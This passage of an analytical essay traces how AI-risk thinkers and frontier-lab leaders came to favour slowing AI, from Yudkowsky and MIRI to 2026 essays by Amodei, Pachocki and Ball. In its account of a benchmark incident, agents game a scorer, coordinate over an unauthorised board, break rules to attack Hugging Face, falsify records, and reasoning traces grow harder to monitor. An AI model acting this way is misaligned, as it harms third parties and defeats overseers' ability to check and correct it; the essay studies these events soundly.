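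All of this comes from Yudkowsky's own account, written about six years later in a series of essays that used his mistakes to teach better reasoning. A sudden awakening suits that purpose better than a slow one. Even the date is uncertain, because *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final realisation in 2003. His documents from 1996 to 2001 confirm his earlier beliefs and show that he took up friendliness without slowing down, but there is little evidence for the turn itself except his memory.

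The Institute's next actions suggest a smaller change than the essay does. It cancelled Flare in 2003, but in April of that year Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers", according to Timelines Wiki. A reader of the 2008 essay quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like someone to work on enhancing human intelligence. He stayed with AI because too few people would support such work, while computers kept getting faster. The reader could not tell whether he wrote this before or after his realisation. Either way, the shift was partial. In 2002 he still aimed to build superintelligence, but only once he knew how to make it safe.

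### Being beaten and being wrong

Yudkowsky, generalizing from his own experience, wrote that AI researchers can easily imagine someone else solving the problem first. They can picture the headlines, and those who have started companies know they could run out of money. He doubted that the possibility of making a mistake and killing six billion people felt as real to them. So when someone suggests delaying for safety, they reply, as he used to, that a more careless project will win, because that is the failure they fear.

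He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and his only evidence was himself. The claim resembles Karnofsky's later view that people are drawn to competition by default. It is plausible, since researchers have all seen a colleague publish first but have never seen an AI kill everyone. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could picture the disaster vividly and race anyway. To support the claim, Yudkowsky would have had to show that developers slow down once the danger feels real to them. He had done so himself, but people who felt the danger and carried on would have had less reason to write an essay about it.

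A vivid picture can also mislead in the other direction. One reader compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt that heaven exists. The reader objected that a large enough loss seems to justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster. Another replied that probability still matters, because if the danger from AI were small enough, the money would do more good protecting the Earth from asteroids. Yudkowsky's case for stopping therefore needs a reason to think that disaster is likely. His reason was that very few possible designs were safe, so a developer who didn't know how to find one would need to be very lucky.

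### Whether the most cautious can win

The most serious objection came from Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that Yudkowsky was attempting a harder version of the problem than other groups, with fewer methods, and would probably not finish first. If so, Yudkowsky's work was unlikely to affect the future. Another reader put it more briefly: "The race doesn't usually go to the most cautious." Legg also thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things.

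Legg worried about safety, and complained that most AI researchers he talked to thought such worries were "nuts". If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. Because the first powerful AI was likely to be the one that mattered, he wanted to make it as safe as possible.

One reader answered that building AI first is pointless without a plan that leads to a good outcome, because beating a careless project helps only if one's own AI would do better. But the reader allowed that in an emergency, a design with a known 1 per cent chance of success would be worth using if disaster was otherwise 99.9 per cent certain.

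Legg and his critic therefore disagreed less about racing than about how much incomplete safety work helps. Suppose a careless project gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of survival and a hurried but careful one gives it 10 per cent. Legg's careful builder should hurry, because finishing first makes survival ten times as likely. If the hurried project also gives only 1 per cent, finishing first gains nothing. Yudkowsky's own reply was closer to the second case. He said that safety could not be added to a finished AI as a module, and that other projects were ignoring even the basic problems he had already identified. When Legg said that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, Yudkowsky replied that in that case "we're all doomed".

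Another reader expected a range of better and worse outcomes, rather than a test that humanity would either pass or fail. If that is right, partial safety work is worth more, which supports Legg's position. Neither Legg nor Yudkowsky could show how much an extra year of work would improve safety, and Legg's position depends on that as much as Yudkowsky's does.

### From building safe AI to asking for a halt

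MIRI changed more slowly than its founder. In 2007, about five years after Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to write code, it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. The next year it helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's project to build AGI. MIRI's official purpose was still to develop "safe, stable" AGI. Goertzel stepped down in 2010 after MIRI lost interest in OpenCog. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described MIRI's mission as lowering the risks of AI.

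The statements of purpose that Timelines Wiki reproduces show building AI gradually become less important:

| From | What MIRI said about building AI |
|---|---|
| 2000 | It would create a friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007 | It would develop safe AGI and foster a research community |
| 2010 | It would develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI |
| 2013 | It would research safety, raise awareness and give advice, and build such an AI only "as necessary" |

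In 2013 the Institute took its present name, cut back its public outreach and turned to the mathematics of friendly AI. This followed from Yudkowsky's conclusion in 2002 that nobody should build a superintelligence without first understanding how to make it safe. But the plan required the theory to be ready before anyone else's AI. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help others build more capable systems. At the end of 2020 it said that the main research it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed.

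In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to be willing to destroy any data centre that violated it, by air strike if necessary. He expected a superhuman AI built by anything like current methods to kill everyone on Earth, and he thought solving alignment might take decades. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause, but he thought that was too little, so he had not signed it.

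In an interview that spring, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was in some ways more capable than he had expected its type of AI to become. He put the chance that GPT-5 would not end the world above 50 per cent. But he thought that by then companies might have built AI into everything, which would make halting AI development harder politically and technically. He also expected better algorithms to make any cap on computing power less effective.

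MIRI adopted the same goal in its strategy update of January 2024. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it put policy and public communication ahead of its own research and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards superhuman AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book whose title is their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Aguirre, they argue that developers who train an AI system cannot choose the goals it ends up with.

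The word "anyone" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* means that it doesn't matter who builds first, which removes the reason for racing. In 2002 Yudkowsky stopped trusting his own project as it then stood. By 2023 he no longer expected any project, including MIRI's, to succeed in time. He no longer feared not building, except in the sense that he still wanted a good superintelligence one day.

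### A record of confident predictions

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers, even though Yudkowsky had helped to invent the arguments for AI risk and had probably thought about them longer than anyone else. Garfinkel's reason was that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. As a young man, Yudkowsky had thought that nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade, and he had founded an organisation partly to prevent it. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI.

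The early plan supports the criticism. Yudkowsky gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 if progress continued at the same pace, but the world-destroying kind he had in mind still does not exist. His guess of 2020 for AI looks better, and 2005 to 2010 was a target rather than a forecast.

Some of Garfinkel's readers thought it unfair to hold such early work against Yudkowsky, and compared it to digging up a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people start an organisation and spend years of their working life on a school essay. He conceded that he had picked examples that came to mind, which he had called cherry-picked from the start, and later said that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion.

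The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended Yudkowsky more broadly, arguing that other thinkers have cleaner records mostly because they never made any large claims, and that a mixed record comes with working on a new subject. He thought people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, perhaps by halving his probabilities, but still take his general view seriously. In Ngo's opinion, a factor of two seldom changes what anyone should do.

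Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the numbers matter a great deal to people who have to make decisions. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. At that level, work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity would have only a ten-thousandth of its usual value, because humanity would survive AI in only one future in 10,000. If the chance of doom was below 50 per cent, the same work would keep more than half its value. Shah was no longer sure the figure was right, but the example shows why Ngo's defence works better for choosing which dangers to study than for dividing money between them.

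The dispute also affects how much we can infer from Yudkowsky's change of mind. He dropped the belief that a superintelligence would be good, but he was sure both before and after that humanity would soon face extinction and that he knew what had to happen first. In 2008 a reader asked him how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in what he now thought. He replied that it was easy to profess either confidence or doubt, and that people should look at what he did. His mistakes had made him demand far more of an AI design before he would rely on it, and had kept him from writing any code. This higher standard is a good safeguard against repeating his first mistake, but it would not correct an overestimate of the danger.

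## Evidence from the systems themselves: AI developers in 2026

Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002 by thinking about hypothetical machines, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both expected human-level AI to be decades away, changed theirs by 2023 after observing real ones. Hinton was surprised that a language model with far fewer connections than a human brain could know so much more than any person, and that identical copies of a model could share whatever each one learned. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. Bengio was surprised by how well ChatGPT handled language, and within months he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause.

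Hinton worked on AI to understand how brains learn, and Bengio expected the work to do good. Neither was trying to keep AI from somebody worse. In 2023 Hinton consoled himself with the thought that someone else would have done the same research, but this was an excuse he offered afterwards, not his reason for starting. Because of the models, both men came to believe that a danger they had thought remote was close. To test whether such evidence can outweigh a fear of falling behind, we need to look at people who already had a rival in mind when they saw it. Several of them ran or advised frontier developers in 2026.

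### Amodei's two reasons

In January 2026 Amodei still feared authoritarian rivals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an essay in which he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He named AI companies as the next tier of risk, by implication including his own. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

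By September, Amodei had become convinced that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough and that developers also had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but he argued that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

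The forecast depends on both reasons. If AI stopped improving, a swarm like the one in July would stay about as dangerous as it was then. The forecast also assumes that later agents will be no better aligned. Amodei gave no calculation for the 6 to 12 months.

He said a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to be worth studying, but this does not explain what changed in 2026. At Davos in January he already wished for five to ten more years, so he must have thought then that developers could use the time. Something else changed between January and September, and the timing is consistent with the two reasons he gave.

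By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about the ability to slow AI development. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, and Amodei was among them. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic explained its support by citing its June research on recursive self-improvement, which it said pointed to a need for tools to pace development deliberately. Amodei's first reason was therefore already influencing the company a month before outside investigators reported on the attack. Anthropic wanted the means to slow down at that point, and Amodei wanted to use them by September.

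The signatures may also have influenced Amodei in a way he did not mention. He had just seen hundreds of his rivals' employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, endorse the idea of pacing. In a trust dilemma, a player who becomes more confident that a rival will hold back has more reason to hold back too, even if the player fears the technology no more than before.

### What he kept

Amodei still did not want to halt training, and he expected progress to seem fast even with pacing. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He thought developers could use that time to make AI much safer without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead.

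He also still feared China. According to The Indian Express, he argued that American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese laboratories could keep advancing. He supported export controls on chips, action against smuggling, and measures to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying frontier models by training on their outputs. He thought that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, the two countries would have more room to negotiate limits. They could start with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and with testing before release, and perhaps later agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement.

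Nothing in the essay suggests that Amodei came to see a Chinese victory as less bad. In the illustrative model's terms, his estimates of the danger of racing rose while v stayed low. A player in that position wants joint restraint but refuses to hold back alone, which is close to what he proposed. The one step Anthropic took alone was to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), which does not slow anything by itself.

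Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubted that a year or two would be enough to make the risk from superintelligence very small. He thought developers would need many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, Amodei cannot have both enough time and a secure lead unless China slows down too.

### What the agents did in July

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI had been running a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can break into test software through a known weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called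 a flag.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Faults in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found other agents. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

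METR concluded that the agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they kept going because they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face while trying to learn how the scorer worked, which METR thought was a more important motive than stealing answers. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never implemented the check they expected, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

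Some details support Amodei's description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents also joined the attack after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

The agents did not do everything that a system trying to escape would do. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, pointed out that they never copied themselves to other computers or tried to find somewhere else to run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, noted that they also followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents will break rules to reach a goal, but weak evidence that they seek power or survival for its own sake. Amodei's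 argument depends only on the first point, because a more capable swarm could do enormous damage while pursuing nothing more than a test score.

The findings about the agents' aims are less certain than those about their numbers. METR worked from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, left out earlier incidents during training, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted that in some decisions about wording it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

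A commenter on an online posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. He wanted the kind of access that American crash investigators get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR itself called for such investigations. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without this, outsiders know roughly what the agents were trying to do but not what in their training caused it, so they cannot easily predict whether the next model will behave the same way.

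### Carelessness or misalignment

Some people attributed the attack to ordinary negligence. Alberto mentioned this reading of the year's AI hacks but did not argue for it. The facts partly support it, since OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not complete, failed to keep the agents apart, and connected them to systems through which they could reach the internet. If carelessness is the whole explanation, the remedy is better security, and slowing capability growth would add little.

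Amodei replied to a version of this argument by pointing out that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. This shows the problem was not unique to OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out negligence, since a whole industry can be careless. A better reply is that security failures explain how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they did, since most software doesn't attack anything when security fails. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

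Negligence may also be a reason to slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams neglect safety because a close rival would otherwise overtake them. If OpenAI was careless because it was in a hurry, a slower race would have made the attack less likely, even with the same training for the agents. Anyone who blames carelessness should at least ask what caused it, though nobody has shown that it was haste.

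### Losing sight of what models are thinking

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) was more troubled by a loss of visibility than by the attack itself. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention. Researchers can therefore read the text to find out how the model reached a decision. This was OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods worked.

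Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. He was hopeful that researchers could repair the method or combine it with ways of reading a model's internal activity.

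METR's findings about the agents' aims depended largely on written reasoning of this kind. If this method keeps getting less reliable, the next investigators may see the same behaviour and understand it less. A period without visible misbehaviour would also be less reassuring. Anyone waiting for a worse incident before changing their mind might then not see the evidence in time.

Pachocki was already concerned in mid-2023, when he and a colleague, after seeing the first results that convinced him reasoning models would work, spent the night at the office wondering how to alert people to what was coming. But he kept building. He wrote that from about 2017 OpenAI had sought far more computing power than it had planned, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. That is a fear of not building, though he did not say who he did not want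 to leave AGI to.

In 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that greatly accelerating such research was not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively. Few participants have described a prisoner's dilemma so plainly. He also argued that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. This was a new reason to keep building, and he considered it the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

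He partly acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that every developer that builds a stronger model for defence gives the others something new to defend against. He warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared the same safety standards.

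His shift resembles Amodei's but is easier to miss because the fear was older. He was less confident in his instruments and expected more strongly that AI would soon drive its own development. He thought racing at all costs would seem absurd to anyone who "internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Yudkowsky had said much the same about his own delay.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

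Amodei's first reason is harder for outsiders to check than the attack, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic published a report that month on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called it arguably the most important development in a busy few weeks for the company. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

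These achievements show that AI can do more of the work, but not how much faster AI research is going. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI, which seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that progress had become drastically faster since the summer.

Both could be true, because AI could write all of the code without doubling the pace of research. Suppose writing code used to take 40 per cent of the time on a research project, and AI cuts that to nothing. The project still takes 60 per cent as long as before, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would still have to choose questions, run experiments and wait for computers to finish. Pachocki thought better algorithms tend to come with more computing power. If he is right, a shortage of chips could hold back even a laboratory full of automated researchers.

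An increase of 1.7 times would be a large change, and Amodei's warning was about where the trend leads. But a few months is too short to establish a trend, and the finding counts against the stronger claim that AI was already advancing rapidly by itself. Amodei and Pachocki were describing something they expected to become uncontrollable. They relied on unpublished results, and their companies profit when customers and investors believe their models are powerful. Their warnings are more credible because they led research at competing companies and reached similar conclusions within a week of each other. However, they read each other's work, and Amodei linked to Pachocki's essay as evidence.

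### Ball's change of words

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, rejected the idea of AI as a race in an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. In an essay published by early September, he wrote about what the computer scientist Dawn Song calls self-sovereign AI, meaning agents that copy themselves between computers, earn money to pay their own running costs, and have no owner who can switch them off. He called their arrival inevitable.

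Ball wanted every such agent to have a permanent identifier, like an American Social Security number, but he did not ask for a slowdown. He thought a complete ban would drive agents into crime, much as the war on drugs had worsened some drug problems. With identifiers, businesses could trace an agent to a responsible person or, if it had none, refuse to deal with it once it broke the law. A lawful agent could keep earning money to cover its costs. Because running AI costs money, agents cannot spread without limit if nobody will pay them or sell them computing power.

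Ball accepted something close to the premise "someone will build it anyway" and concluded that people should prepare, so the premise does not have to lead to racing. But his case for inevitability is weaker than his case for preparing. He had met well-resourced people who told him that they intended to release such agents deliberately. That is a good reason to expect some, but it doesn't show that nothing could delay them or limit their number, and his own proposal assumes that institutions can still do a good deal. One reader called it outrageous that people at AI companies kept telling the public it was all inevitable.

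In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball said that he had held these concerns for years but had written about them only in tamer terms. He apologised for this and blamed the unpleasantness and loss of influence that came with being labelled a "doomer". He had also become a father eight months earlier. By his own account, his public statements changed while his beliefs stayed much the same. The attack gave him a vivid example of something he already expected. Amodei and Pachocki made new recommendations as well as using new language, so the three essays, published within about two weeks, do not show that all three people changed their minds.

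### Why others were unmoved

An incident gives people reason to change their minds only if they think it was more likely if one view is true than if another is. Suppose someone puts the chance that today's methods produce dangerously misaligned agents at 20 per cent, and thinks an attack like July's is three times as likely if they do as if they don't. The attack should raise that estimate to about 43 per cent. Someone who started at 90 per cent should go up only to about 96. Someone who thinks ordinary carelessness would have led to the same attack just as often has no reason to change their estimate.

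Even people who already worried about AI reacted differently depending on what they had expected. One of the investigators at OpenAI wrote, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. Ball thought the incident pointed to a future that had been obvious for years.

People also disagreed about what would come next. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi traced many of the disputes about pacing to different expectations of how fast AI would improve if nobody intervened. Two people could accept everything in METR's report and still disagree about whether to slow down, because someone who expects slow improvement sees the attack as a fault that engineers have time to fix, while someone who expects much stronger agents within a year sees it as an early warning that did unusually little harm.

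Others accepted the danger but feared a rival more. Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join one, and said, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Taken literally, his statement sets v at zero, which is enough reason to race a rival who is also racing, regardless of what happened at Hugging Face.

Mistrust of the people delivering the warning also mattered. The investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was winning the race and Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Karpf doubted that anyone could read Amodei's essay neutrally, because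 readers' judgment of it would depend on whether they saw him as a responsible leader or a salesman.

This is a reasonable way to treat a claim that rests on a company's private results, such as the speed of its research, but it is less reasonable for the attack, which outside investigators examined and which embarrassed the company responsible. Amodei and his rivals did stand to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment, but OpenAI's own chief scientist reached much the same conclusion about the need to slow down.

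People at one company who saw much the same evidence could also agree about the danger and still make different choices. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, but he believed it was trying its best.

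## How private doubt becomes a public position

Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so he had probably believed for years that AI might kill everyone. What was new in September 2026 was that he wrote this under his own name while a senior employee of a frontier developer, in support of a colleague who had just resigned. When a community starts to say something different, its members may have changed their minds, as Yudkowsky did, or they may be saying what they already thought. The people who disagreed may also have left.

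### How a group's stated view can change

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. An AI researcher does this if they would like the industry to slow down but tell colleagues otherwise to avoid seeming disloyal or naive. Kuran calls it "knowledge falsification" when people misrepresent what they believe, such as how dangerous AI is. The best evidence for either would be a difference between what people say under their own names and what the same people say anonymously. Silence alone is weak evidence, because a researcher may keep quiet about a danger because they think publicity would attract more builders, rather than because they fear disapproval.

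Hidden views can come out suddenly, because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do so. Kuran illustrated this in 1991 while explaining why so few people had foreseen the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. In his example, ten people will each oppose the government openly once a certain share of the group already does. One will do so even if nobody else does, two need 20 per cent, and the rest need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. At first only one person speaks, since one in ten is too few for anyone else. Suppose one of the two people at 20 per cent then has a bad experience with an official and now needs only 10. She joins in, which brings the total to 20 per cent and persuades the next person, and so on. Nine of the ten end up in open opposition, although only one of the eight who joined had changed her mind.

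In such a cascade, a small cause typically leads to a large change, later speakers point to earlier ones, and the people with the most to lose speak last. An informational cascade can look the same from outside, but there people who are unsure treat others' statements as evidence and come to believe them. Their beliefs do change, though they may have learned only who is worried about AI.

A group's stated view can also change because some members leave, even if nobody changes what they believe or say. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers want to slow down and 15 of those resign, the share who want to slow down falls from 30 per cent to about 18, and the company looks more confident. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its strongest critics. Detecting this effect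 requires tracking individuals, because a shift in the group's average could also mean that people changed their minds.

### Why the community kept quiet

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, donors and policy specialists who try to prevent disasters caused by AI. For years most of them avoided publicity. They feared that public or political attention might start a race to superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The fear had some basis. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took their concerns from a few blogs to the *New York Times* best-seller list and helped inspire OpenAI.

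Some researchers withheld their results too, as MIRI did from 2018. Ajeya Cotra, one of 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, thought that people at MIRI and elsewhere had been too secretive. They feared that publishing would help developers, create excitement about AGI and attract investment. Their secrecy was a strategy, and it doesn't show that anyone was hiding an opinion for fear of colleagues.

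Most of the community also thought that slowing AI was hopeless or harmful. Three of the interviewees said the community had long underestimated what public support and legislation could do. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could coordinate. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that people who enjoyed technical research had persuaded themselves it was the best way to save the world.

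A more substantial argument was that slowing down would do harm. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on weak models, make progress more abrupt once it ended, and drive work to places with looser rules. Ben Cottier, who wanted more research on regulating computing power, conceded that regulation might slow careful countries and let reckless ones get ahead. People who sincerely made these arguments were not misrepresenting their views. Three interviewees thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake and one supported it. The others may not have had the chance to give their view, and nobody from MIRI took part.

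### Grace's essay and the letters of 2023

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She thought people who feared extinction had dismissed the idea quickly and with little analysis. She found it odd that they had been willing to try building a godlike, perfectly good AI, but thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

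She disputed the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by listing several that societies had held back, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Few of these would have given one country power over the rest, so the list is a weaker answer to people who fear a rival. She replied to them that a race is not worth winning if the winner is likely to die too. She also pointed out that people could slow AI without banning it. They could stop devoting their own careers and money to speeding it up, or help researchers who thought their work might be lethal to stop together.

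Grace's essay probably made the subject easier to raise, because people could now point to a long argument by a respected colleague. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay, and many people who had thought powerful AI was distant were already reconsidering.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

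All three did sign a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released that May. Its single sentence declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then became much harder to argue that people in the industry had to hide a belief that AI might kill everyone, because their own chief executives had endorsed that belief. But the statement didn't commit anyone to anything, and a researcher could agree with it and still be afraid to say that the company should slow down.

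### The 2025 statement and the price of signing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

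Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, invited the chief executive of every American frontier developer to sign, and none did. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), he also described an employee of a leading company who said he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. This is preference falsification in Kuran's sense, though one second-hand case cannot show how common it was. Tegmark suggested that nervous employees could avoid going first by emailing him a promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did. Each could choose the number, which is the threshold in Kuran's example.

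A commenter from OpenAI doubted that anyone there would suffer for signing. As far as he knew, nobody had faced pushback for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Another commenter replied that people probably also worried about how attitudes might change later. Even if the first commenter was right, employees who expected punishment would still have kept quiet.

Others declined because they disagreed. The OpenAI commenter thought "superintelligence" was too vague to prohibit and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. One person who had signed the extinction statement refused to sign this one because it demanded public support, noting that smallpox vaccines and seat-belt laws had also been unpopular.

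| Statement | What it asked for | Response of the leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the largest models | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign |
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | All three signed |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No chief executive of an American frontier developer signed |
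| July 2026 | Government help in developing the means to slow AI | Amodei signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The leaders endorsed the statements that left their companies free to carry on for the time being. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of what a statement would have required them to give up than of how dangerous they thought AI was.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark concluded that the community had split into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first and safely. People in Camp B think racing to superintelligence is wrong because nobody could control it or because it would lead to tyranny or extinction. He associated Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding safety standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts have approved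 them. The camps resemble Karnofsky's two frames, except that Karnofsky thought one person could give weight to both.

Several readers objected to the division. One worried that naming two sides would harden them and leave less room for views in between. The same reader noted that Tegmark complained of oversimplification but did not distinguish people who never want superintelligence from those who would accept it once it was safe. Others answered that, for now, both groups want to stop the race. This is a good reply as long as the choice is whether to race, but the two groups would disagree if researchers found a convincing method of alignment.

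Another reader suggested dividing people by what they think is feasible. Some work on safe superintelligence because they think the race is almost impossible to stop, some try to stop the race because they think safety is almost impossible under competition, and some are unsure and want to fund both. A critic called the unsure position fake, claiming that most people who profess it actually support racing. Someone else replied that people can sincerely hold a view that a critic finds confused. The critic was alleging a kind of preference falsification, but had no better evidence than people usually have about one another's motives.

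A reader who leaned towards Camp A thought that Camp B neglected politics. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty far wider than any that exists, while Russia was at war in Europe, and did not explain how governments would reach it. The reader would have found a narrower proposal more persuasive, such as one modelled on New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The reader also doubted that humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence, because developers could learn from systems just short of it.

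One commenter used to want to build AI before someone evil did, but changed sides when he realised how hard alignment was. He still spent much of his effort trying to make Camp A's projects less deadly, because he expected Camp B to fail. His conduct only partly followed his change of belief, so he does not obviously fit either of Tegmark's two categories.

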